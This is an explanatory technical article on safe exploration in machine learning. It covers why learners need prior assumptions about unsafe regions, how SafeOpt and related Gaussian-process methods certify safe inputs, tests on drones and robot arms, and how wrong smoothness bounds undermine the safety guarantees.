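# Building Prior Knowledge about Unsafe Regions into Constrained Learning

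## Why a learner needs assumptions about danger before it starts

Safe learning is a branch of machine learning and control theory that studies systems that improve by trial and error when some trials do irreversible damage. This problem arises when a therapist chooses stimulation patterns for a spinal implant, an engineer tunes a drone's controller, or a rover crosses unmapped ground on Mars. The direct way to find out what a setting or a route does is to try it, but some hurt the patient or wreck the machine. Ordinary trial-and-error methods, the best known of which is reinforcement learning (learning from rewards how to act), mostly assume that every mistake is recoverable. A learner that can't assume this needs some other assumption about danger before it starts.

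*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) defines the basic problem. In each round, the learner picks an input x, such as a stimulation pattern, from a set of possible inputs and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown function at x. It has to find the input with the highest value while keeping the value at or above a safety threshold h in every round, including the rounds spent learning. The same function measures both reward and safety. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) instead uses separate functions for reward and safety. The learner maximizes an unknown reward f(x) while keeping an unknown safety function s(x) at or above h. The survey also includes a budget of permitted failures, which can be large when a failure means a crashed simulation but is zero in much of the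 literature.

### Why nothing works without assumptions

Suppose the learner has tried some inputs, all of them safe, and could next try a new input x. Two candidate safety functions agree at every input tried so far, but with the safety threshold at 0, the first has the value +1 at x, which is safe, and the second has −1, which is unsafe. The data fit both functions equally well, so the learner will behave the same way whichever one is true. If it tries x, it fails when the second function is true, and if it never tries x, it stays safe but never learns that x was safe when the first is true. Randomizing doesn't help, because the probability of trying x is then the probability of failing when the second function is true. More measurements at other inputs don't help either, as long as the value at one input has no bearing on the value at another.

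Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without assumptions, any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and the agent cannot predict which. For reinforcement learning, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) conclude in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* that an agent with no information about the system cannot ensure, even with high probability, that it will explore without violations.

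Before its first measurement, a learner has no grounds for calling anything safe, as Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. The usual remedy is to give the learner a safe seed, which is an input or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) known to be safe at the outset. The learner has to know which input or policy this is. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that the existence of a safe policy does not protect a learner that has yet to find it.

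However, a learner with only a seed can only repeat it, because nothing links one input to the next. A structural prior provides that link through an assumption about the unsafe region made before learning starts, whether a probability distribution or a fixed bound.

Even with a seed of known safe actions and an assumption about the form of the constraint, a learner may be unable to identify any other safe action. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an example. The learner knows that the constraint is linear, which is a strong assumption. Each action is a list of numbers, and it is safe if a weighted sum of those numbers is at most zero. The learner doesn't know the weights, and its seed contains only the action whose numbers are all zero. The weighted sum for that action is zero whatever the weights are, so trying it teaches the learner nothing, and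 the learner can never certify a second action as safe.

Sridharan and Yoo prove a general result that covers every such case. Suppose a learner starts with a set of safe actions, and even knowing the exact constraint value at each of them would not let it confirm that any action outside the set is safe. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse, by at least c, than the best safe action overall. If the learner guarantees safety in every round, it loses at least c per round compared with the best safe action, however much experience it gains. Over T rounds, it loses at least cT.

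### Failure, danger and certified safety

In the problem Sui and colleagues study, each trial starts afresh, so whether an input is safe doesn't depend on earlier trials. For a system that moves through a sequence of states, the failure set must be distinguished from the unsafe set. The failure set contains the harmful states or outcomes themselves, such as a collision. The unsafe set contains the failure set plus every state from which no action can prevent failure. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the difference with a toy spaceship that crashes in state 5. In state 4 it has not crashed yet, but it eventually will, whatever action it takes. State 4 is therefore in the unsafe set but not the failure set, and a method that only tries to stop the system from entering the failure set will react too late.

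The safe set is what a method certifies as safe under its assumptions. It is often smaller than the truly safe region, and if the assumptions are false, it may include unsafe points. At best, it would match what control theorists call the viability kernel, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines as the largest set of acceptable states within which some control law can keep the system for all time. The unsafe set is everything outside the kernel.

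These terms vary in meaning between papers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls every state outside the failure set "safe", even if failure is unavoidable from there. It reserves "viable" for states from which some policy avoids failure with high probability over a limited horizon.

Exploration is also harder when the learner has to move through its environment. A rover has to drive to a safe spot, and the route may be unsafe. Murali and colleagues therefore let their learner enter a state only if it can get there from states already certified as safe and return through certified states.

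### The simplest structural prior: a limit on slope

Suppose the safety function cannot change faster than a known rate L. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous with constant L:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

From one measured point x′ the learner can then certify any x for which

s(x′) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose the learner measures s(0) = 1, the threshold is 0 and the slope is at most 2. In the worst case, s falls at the full rate, so its value at distance d from the origin is at least 1 − 2d. This is non-negative up to d = 0.5, so one measurement and the slope limit are enough to show that every point between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe.

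If the true slope limit is 4, the value at 0.5 may be as low as 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, but the learner would classify that point as safe and go there. If it had assumed a limit of 4 from the start, it would have correctly certified only the points within 0.25.

With the right limit, the safe set can grow. If L is still 2 and the learner measures 0.8 at x = 0.5, it can certify points up to 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9, measure again there, and repeat the process. If the value at 0.5 had been exactly 0, the learner could not have certified any new points from that measurement. Noise also shortens the steps. If the learner knows s(0) only to within 0.2, it has to use 0.8 instead of 1, and the first radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

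Sui and colleagues apply this rule repeatedly until it yields nothing new, and they measure success against the best input in the region reached that way, rather than the best input overall. If the function dips below the threshold between x = 1 and x = 1.5 and has a high peak at x = 2, a learner that starts from 0 never reaches the peak.

Measurements alone cannot determine L. The steepest slope between measured points gives only a lower bound, since the function may drop more sharply between them. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore treats L as given, along with the known safe inputs. Murali and colleagues also assume a known L, and suggest that it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the smoothness bound usually used with Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions). That may be so, but an estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.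 Choosing a very high L to be safe can also stall learning. In the experiments of *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), too large an L could leave the algorithm with no candidate for expanding the safe set once predicted values came near the threshold.

A correct slope limit can also be useless if the agent is far from any situation known to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that in each round either commits to a fixed policy, whose reward may be arbitrarily negative, or abstains, which earns zero and reveals nothing. Committing is known to earn a positive reward at one reference point, and the reward obeys a slope limit L. Suppose the reward at that point is 1, L = 2, and every situation the agent meets is at a distance of 10. One permitted reward function still has the value 1 in those situations, while another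 has fallen to 1 − 2 × 10 = −19, so the two-worlds argument applies even with the slope limit. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the distance grows with the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss per round that shrinks to zero.

### Constraints and guarantees of different strength

So far the constraint has applied to every trial. Much of reinforcement learning uses a weaker constraint, which limits the expected total cost of a run. For example, if a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a policy that crashes once every ten runs on average satisfies a limit of 0.1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to positive limits because they permit some violations and require someone to pick an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. If costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero restores the strict requirement, since any chance of a crash would make the expected total positive.

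The weaker kind of constraint is popular partly because it is much easier to satisfy. Sridharan and Yoo show that when only the sum of the constraint values over all rounds has to stay small relative to the number of rounds, the learner can play actions that the data have not yet ruled out. It finds the boundary of the safe region by occasionally crossing it. When the constraint must hold on every round, the learner has to infer the boundary using only safe actions, and the impossibility results apply to this case.

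Guarantees also differ in strength, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three levels. At the strongest level, the constraint holds at all times. At the second, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, the method only encourages compliance, for instance through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost.

At the middle level, the probability may refer to one step or to the whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps unharmed is about 37%. Plaut and colleagues make the same distinction when they require the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average chance per round, to approach zero. Sui and colleagues prove the stronger, whole-run guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in any round falls below the threshold, where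 δ is a failure probability chosen in advance.

Some guarantees combine these types. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode of exploration has an expected cost below the limit, though the actual cost of a particular episode can still exceed its expected cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) caps the probability of failure throughout training and states that this bounds the number of failures but does not reduce it to zero.

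None of these figures accounts for a false assumption. The δ in the theorem of Sui and colleagues allows for unlucky noise, but not for a true slope limit of 4 when the learner assumed 2. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

### The kinds of assumption in use

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), compares the prior knowledge each family of methods needs with the guarantee it can give. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the system, needs "generally little" prior knowledge, and the survey lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic". Methods that model the system's motion with a Gaussian process need a good deal more prior knowledge, including a noise model and a description of how values at different points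 relate. In return, they can satisfy constraints with a stated probability.

Most of the assumptions in use fall into four kinds.

| Kind of assumption | What somebody must supply beforehand | What the learner can do with it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | A limit on how much safety differs between similar inputs | Certify the neighbors of tested inputs | The true function is steeper |
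| Dynamics | A model of how the system moves, with a bound on errors and disturbances | Work out which states lead to failure without visiting them | A disturbance exceeds the bound |
| Trusted fallback | A policy or a supervisor that is safe to rely on | Explore while keeping a way to retreat | The fallback fails in an unfamiliar situation |
| Known set of possibilities | A class of candidate constraints or worlds that includes the true one | Act only where every candidate that still fits the data is safe | The truth is not in the class |

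Actual methods combine several assumptions. Murali and colleagues, for example, assume a slope limit, a safe seed and full knowledge of which state each action leads to.

The last kind is the most general, and in a sense it includes the others, since a slope limit also rules out candidate functions. Sridharan and Yoo build their algorithm on it. The learner starts with a class of possible constraint functions, discards those that fit the measurements too poorly, and plays an action only if it is safe under every remaining function. The algorithm therefore relies on the true function being in the class from the start. Plaut and colleagues raise that difficulty for Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution over possible worlds. The distribution has to include the true world, or a close approximation, and the computation has to remain feasible. A finite list of worlds would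 meet both conditions, but they consider it unrealistic for many real settings.

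## Smoothness assumptions in safe Bayesian optimization

A slope limit uses each measurement on its own. If a learner has measured the value 1 at two neighboring points, the limit still lets the function drop at the full rate just beyond them, even though the two equal readings suggest that it is flat there. Safe Bayesian optimization starts from a richer smoothness assumption, under which every prediction uses all the measurements together. Bayesian optimization finds the best input of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure. It fits a probabilistic model to the measurements so far and uses the model to pick the next trial. The safe version adds the rule that no trial may produce a value below a threshold.

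### Gaussian process regression

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Two ingredients define it. One is a mean function, which most authors set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

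k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2l²))

The length scale l sets how quickly the correlation between function values falls with the distance between their inputs. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of l and about 0.01 at 3l. A measurement is therefore informative about values at inputs well within l of it but provides almost no information about values at inputs 3l away.

Suppose the learner has measured t values with noise of variance λ². Given these data, the distribution over functions is again a Gaussian process, with mean and variance

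μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the vector of measured values, kₜ(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each measured input, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the measurements.

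The width of the uncertainty band depends on where the learner measured, but the measured values yₜ do not appear in the variance formula. As long as the kernel settings stay fixed, a reading that contradicts the kernel therefore does not widen the band.

### The RKHS norm

A safety guarantee requires an assumption about the true function. One option is to assume that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Safe Bayesian optimization usually assumes instead that the function is fixed and not too complex, as measured by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

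These functions are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). With the squared-exponential kernel above, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that changes sharply needs large positive and negative weights close together, and its norm is much higher.

A norm bound rules out the second world from the earlier argument, in which the function is +1 at the tested input and −1 at the next one, by limiting how quickly the function can fall. To fall from +1 to −1, a function needs a norm of at least 2.25 over one length scale, 4.1 over half a length scale, and 20 over a tenth. A learner that knows the norm is at most 4 can therefore exclude such a fall within half a length scale.

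The bound involves no probability. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that an adversary could choose the function, provided its norm respects the bound. The norm bound also implies a slope limit of the kind in the previous section. As Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause explain in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a function with norm at most B changes by at most B times the distance between two inputs, if the kernel itself defines the distance:

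d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′))

On a finite set of inputs, every function has a finite norm under kernels such as the squared exponential, as Sui and colleagues point out in a footnote. Assuming that the norm is finite therefore rules out no functions. The restriction comes from assuming that the norm is at most B, a number that somebody supplies.

### What one measurement can certify

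Take the squared-exponential kernel with unit variance, a safety threshold of 0, and a single noiseless measurement of 1 at x = 0. At distance d, write ρ = exp(−d²/(2l²)) for the correlation with the measured value. The posterior mean is then ρ and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). Without noise, the true function differs from the mean by at most B standard deviations, so the learner can certify the point if

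ρ − B√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

d ≤ l · √(ln(1 + 1/B²)).

For B = 2 this gives about 0.47l, and for B = 4 about 0.25l, with the same data. A learner that assumes B = 2 would classify a point at distance 0.47l as safe, but a function of norm 4 can pass through the same measurement and fall to −0.84 there.

The slope limit in kernel distance gives nearly the same radii from this one measurement, 0.52l and 0.25l. The Gaussian process does better with several measurements. Suppose the learner with B = 2 measures again at 0.4l and again reads 1. It can then certify points out to about 1.03l with the Gaussian process, but only to 0.92l with the slope limit, which does not take into account that the two readings were equal.

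### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui and colleagues built the SafeOpt algorithm on these assumptions. It needs a finite list of inputs, a kernel, a slope limit L, a threshold h and a safe seed. Each round has five steps.

1. **Confidence bounds.** For every input, SafeOpt computes the interval μ(x) ± √βₜ · σ(x) from the data so far and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call the ends lo(x) and hi(x). Because of the intersection, lo(x) can only rise and hi(x) can only fall.
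2. **Certified safe set.** An input x′ joins the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies lo(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance that goes with the slope limit.
3. **Candidate maximizers.** These are the certified inputs that could still be the best, meaning that hi(x) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
4. **Candidate expanders.** These are the certified inputs that could enlarge the safe set. If the value at x turned out to be as high as hi(x), the slope limit would certify at least one new input.
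5. **Next trial.** Among the candidate maximizers and expanders, SafeOpt tries the input with the widest interval.

The learner uses upper bounds only to choose where to measure. An expander may look promising because of its upper bound, but a new input joins the safe set only if a lower bound certifies it. The learner can stop once the widest interval among the candidates is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. It then returns the certified input with the highest lower bound.

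Sui and colleagues compared their method, which uses expanders, with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that always tries the certified input with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid, started from 100 random safe seeds for each function, and ran 100 rounds from each seed. Safe-UCB did worse on average because it sometimes ignored low-value points at the edge of the safe set, where measurements would have expanded the set, and got stuck at a local optimum. Both methods very rarely sampled below the safety threshold, whereas an ordinary optimizer without the safety rule did so repeatedly.

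These functions fit the assumptions exactly. The same paper also used real data on movie ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and on muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries, from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt again explored much of the reachable region, and the ordinary optimizer soon made unsafe choices. On the movie data, as in the simulations, SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely.

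### The safety theorem

The theorem of Sui and colleagues adds a second promise to the whole-run safety guarantee: after a finite number of rounds, the input that SafeOpt returns is within ε of the best input it could have reached safely. Both promises hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The promises rest on these assumptions:

- The function's RKHS norm under the chosen kernel is at most B, and the learner knows B.
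- The function obeys the slope limit L, and the learner knows L.
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and it never exceeds a known size.
- The seed contains at least one input, and every input in it is safe.
- The confidence multiplier √βₜ is large enough. It suffices to set βₜ = 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

The original formula has B where this one has B², because its B bounds the squared norm. The quantity γₜ is the largest amount of information that t measurements could yield about the function. For common kernels it grows more slowly than t, since later measurements partly repeat information from earlier ones.

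The safety proof uses a multiplier for which all the intervals contain the true values in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, a certified input x′ is safe, because the true value at x is at least lo(x) and the function cannot fall faster than L between x and x′. The rest of the proof relies on SafeOpt always measuring the most uncertain candidate. While the safe set stays the same, the uncertainty among the candidates must shrink, so after enough rounds either the set grows or the learner knows the candidates' values to within ε. The bound on the number of rounds rises with the number of reachable inputs and with 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four.

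The multiplier in the original theorem is far too cautious to use. Berkenkamp and colleagues replace it with a later result:

√βₜ = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here λ measures the size of the noise, and γ is the information capacity of the measurements made before the current round. For B = 2, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 5, this multiplier is about 3.2. With the same B, δ and γ, the original formula gives about 470 in round 10, which would shrink the certified radius in the one-measurement example to about 0.002l. As the noise goes to zero, the newer multiplier approaches B, the bound used in that example.

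Even the newer formula is uncommon in practice. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behavior. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a constant multiplier roughly corresponds to limiting the probability of failure in each round instead of over the whole run.

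Many implementations also drop the slope limit. They certify an input if its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold, so the smoothness assumption comes entirely from the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this keeps the safety guarantee, but they no longer have a proof that the learner explores everything it could reach. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) certifies points in the same way but computes the bounds differently. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the posterior, so it doesn't need to divide the inputs into a finite grid.

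### What "optimal" means

The theorem still counts only the region reachable from the seed, and noise makes that region smaller. At accuracy ε, an input x′ belongs to it if some reachable x satisfies

f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The region can leave out safe inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a grid with spacing 0.1, the slope limit is 2, and ε is 0.05. An input can then certify its nearest neighbor only if its value is at least 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 above the threshold. A strip of safe inputs with values only 0.1 above the threshold therefore blocks the slope rule just as an unsafe gap would. Perfect measurements would lower the requirement only to 0.2.

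So the choice of seed affects the final result as well as the start. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that a learner with a poor seed and cautious settings may never get beyond its initial region. The theorem would still hold, because the learner would have found the best input within reach, which might be the seed itself.

### Tests on a drone

SafeOpt uses a single function to measure both reward and safety, which suits a patient's response to stimulation better than it suits a robot. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to several safety functions g₁, g₂, …, each of which must stay at or above zero. Their version, SafeOpt-MC, models every function with a Gaussian process and certifies an input only if the lower bounds on the safety functions imply that it meets every constraint. The seed must also meet every constraint.

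The tests used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor tracked by overhead cameras. In the first, the drone had to move 1 meter sideways within a 5-second flight, and the algorithm tuned two gains of a simple controller. Each gain could lie between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The seed was a single stable but sluggish controller with both gains at −0.4. Safety in this test meant not performing much worse than the seed. The length scale was 0.05 for each gain, and the multiplier was a constant 2.

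In 30 flights the algorithm tried no unsafe setting and found a controller with a smooth, fast response. This is encouraging, but 30 flights are too few to show that failures are very rare. If each flight had the same independent risk of failure, 30 flights without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of nearly 10% per flight. The theorem's guarantee for the whole run also did not cover the test, because the multiplier was held constant.

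Berkenkamp and colleagues next tuned a more sophisticated controller and scored it by how closely the drone followed the commanded position. When they again defined safety by performance alone, the algorithm moved toward very aggressive settings, which amplified the sensor noise, and the drone had a serious crash. No choice of B would have made this score a reliable measure of safety, because a controller can track a position well on average and still be about to lose control.

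They then added a separate safety function requiring the drone's angular velocity to stay below 0.5 radians per second. With this constraint, the algorithm explored more heavily damped settings and stopped before violating either limit. The limit left little margin, because the maneuver is hard to perform below about 0.4 radians per second.

A third task was to fly a circle with a radius of 1 meter, with the same limit on angular velocity and a limit of 0.2 meters on the average tracking error. Starting from data at 1 meter per second, the researchers raised the speed in stages. They treated speed as a context, a condition that affects safety but is not chosen by the algorithm. Their kernel assumed that a controller behaves similarly at similar speeds, so flights at one speed also gave information about slightly higher speeds. They reached 1.8 meters per second without breaking a constraint,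 and any faster flight would have exceeded the tracking limit. The theorem for this case also assumes that at least one setting is known to be safe in every context the system encounters. If none is known, the algorithm has to stop for expert input.

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel settings before the first flight. Fitting them to the data during the search is standard in other uses of Gaussian processes, but in safe optimization the fitted bands might not contain the true function. They also used a Matérn kernel, which permits rougher functions than the squared exponential does. Stenger and colleagues report that safe Bayesian optimization has since been used to tune other quadrotors, rotational drives, pendulums and legged robots. Most of these problems have only a few parameters, for reasons explained in a later section. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*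 (2026) adapts the maximizers and expanders to problems where the learner observes only part of its constraint.

### Knowing which direction is dangerous

A smoothness assumption limits how fast safety can change but doesn't specify the direction. In some problems people also know the direction. For instance, the toxicity of many drugs rises with the dose. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, build this knowledge into the prior. Each action has the form (s, x), where s might be the dose of one drug and x the dose of another. The unknown function g(s, x) measures danger, and an action is safe if g(s, x) is at most a threshold h. They assume that, for every x, g increases with s and the action (0, x) is safe.

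The safe doses for each x then form a single interval that starts at zero. The learner has a seed in each interval, so the safe regions for different values of x no longer need to connect. Losalka and Scarlett can therefore measure success against the best safe action anywhere, not just the best one reachable from a given starting point.

Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, also avoids some trials that SafeOpt would use to map boundaries. It assumes that g rises at a minimum rate as s increases and that the reward f rises at no more than a maximum rate. Suppose the danger threshold is 1 and, at the highest dose certified for some x, the lower confidence bound on g is 0.9. If g rises by at least 0.5 per unit of s, the true limit is at most 0.2 units higher. If f rises by at most 1 per unit, raising the dose to that limit adds at most 0.2 to the reward. When the upper bound on f at the highest certified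 dose is 0.6, no safe dose above it can give a reward of more than 0.8. If the learner already has a safe action with a reward of at least 0.85, and no certified dose for this x could match it either, the learner can rule out x permanently.

This reduces cumulative regret, the total amount by which the learner's actions fall short of the best safe action. In a drug trial, regret is the benefit that participants miss while the researchers are learning. Losalka and Scarlett prove that, for the squared-exponential kernel, M-SafeOpt's regret grows more slowly than the number of actions, so the average shortfall goes to zero. In a simulated trial of two drugs, where efficacy peaked at an intermediate dose, M-SafeOpt sampled no unsafe doses and settled near the best combination, while SafeOpt-MC kept returning to the edge of the safe region.

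The simulated toxicity function was monotone by construction, so the experiment does not test the monotonicity assumption. M-SafeOpt still needs norm bounds on both functions. It also requires s = 0 to be safe for every x, which is a strong assumption. In the drug example, every permitted dose of the second drug has to be safe on its own.

### Exploring only what matters

SafeOpt uses trials to learn the whole reachable boundary of the safe region, even when the best input lies well inside it. Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration) to save trials without a new assumption about danger. It checks safety only where the result affects the task, and it works as an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that ignores safety.

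GoOSE maintains two sets of inputs. The pessimistic set contains the inputs that the lower confidence bounds and the slope limit certify as safe. The optimistic set contains the inputs that could be certified if the true values were as high as the upper bounds. The optimizer proposes an input from the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE evaluates it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures certified inputs that are informative about the proposal until the proposal either joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the optimizer proposes another input.

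GoOSE also applies to an agent that moves between states, provided the agent knows where each action leads. It then removes states that the agent cannot reach and leave again by a certified route. In Turchetta and colleagues' experiments on both kinds of problem, GoOSE needed significantly fewer measurements than earlier methods, though its worst-case guarantee is no better. It also cannot cross a gap in the safe region, because every measurement must still lie in the certified set.

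### Crossing unsafe gaps

SafeOpt cannot cross such a gap because it assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial begins. But a robot's operator can often watch the trial and switch controllers before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interventions to reach safe regions that are disconnected from the seed.

GoSafe certifies pairs of a controller setting and a state from which that setting is safe. It begins like SafeOpt, by exploring settings from the robot's normal starting state. It then explores from other starting states, which shows where each known controller could take over safely. It tries uncertified settings only after both steps. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known controller can still rescue it, GoSafe switches to that controller as a fallback policy. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is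 safe, and GoSafe starts another round of local exploration from it.

Baumann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, but exploring the states directly becomes impractical in larger systems. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) collects fallback policies without exploring for them. If a controller completes a safe run, it would also have been safe to start that controller from any state along the way, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Every safe run therefore yields a list of states, each with a working fallback.

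During a trial of an uncertified setting, GoSafeOpt compares the current state x with these stored states. It lets the trial continue as long as some stored state xₛ, with fallback setting aₛ, satisfies

lo(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ).

Here lo(aₛ) is the lower bound on the fallback's safety margin, Lₓ limits how fast that margin changes between states, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements. If the margin is at least 0.5, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.05, the robot may stray up to 0.2 from the stored state before GoSafeOpt intervenes. Ξ matters because the robot may cross this limit between two measurements, and the fallback must still work from wherever the robot ends up.

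Sukhija and colleagues prove that all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike SafeOpt's, their proof needs known values for Lₓ and Ξ and state measurements during the run. It also requires the safety function to be the smallest margin along the path, such as the shortest distance to a wall. The proof does not cover a limit on accumulated damage, because a run could use up part of its allowance before the fallback took over, and the fallback could use up the rest.

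They tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, first in simulation, with 20 runs of 200 trials for each of two tasks. In one task the arm had to reach a target, and an exhaustive search had shown that the safe settings formed two separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best score from the exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe (roughly four unsafe trials in 4,000), compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. The unsafe trials all occurred during ordinary local exploration, and the researchers expect SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

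In the second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path, and neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt for larger problems had any unsafe trials. A method that only discourages unsafe settings performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials. On the physical arm, which had to follow a path near a wall, GoSafeOpt completed three runs of 50 trials without a violation and tracked the path better than the manufacturer's controller settings.

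For the physical arm, Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the kernel settings, the multiplier and the distances that trigger the fallback, then adjusted most of them in careful trials on the hardware. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to verify in practice.

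## Wrong smoothness bounds and their repairs

The safety guarantee of safe Bayesian optimization holds only if the confidence bands contain the true function. The width of these bands depends on B, an assumed upper bound on the function's RKHS norm (its complexity relative to the kernel). Christian Fiedler, Johanna Menn and their co-authors report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid confidence multiplier, and that they found no practical way to obtain B.

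### What a constant multiplier does

Fiedler and his co-authors point out that implementations don't need a constant such as 2 or 3, because a valid multiplier is easy to compute once B is known:

√βₜ = B + (R/λ) · √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here R bounds the spread of the noise, and λ², Kₜ and I are defined as in the Gaussian process formulas. After one measurement with R = λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about B + 3.7. With these values, the term added to B is always above 3, so a constant of 2 is too small for any B.

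To test the constant, the researchers generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. One reason is that the data covered only part of the interval. Far from any data, the band runs from −2 to 2, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

A faulty band doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. The final score in the table rates the input that the algorithm ranks best, from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the true optimum.

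| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Runs with an unsafe trial (worst function) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
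| LoSBO (slope limit only) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

On the worst function, the fixed multiplier led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The valid formula, with B set to a quarter of its true value, led to one in 1,338 runs, although δ allowed at most 100. The averages over all functions are much lower, but a user cannot know beforehand how bad their own function is. If B is too high, the learner often cannot certify anything new as safe.

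These rates depend on the chosen norm of 10. Nobody knows the norm of a real robot's safety function, so the experiment shows that the constant can fail, but not how often it fails on hardware. Fiedler et al. accept that constants have worked well in practice. They object that users can find a good constant only by trial and error, while SafeOpt is meant for problems that allow no errors, even on the first trial.

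Even with a correct norm, SafeOpt can still be unsafe if the kernel's length scale is too long. With the right norm but a length scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had an unsafe trial. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference.

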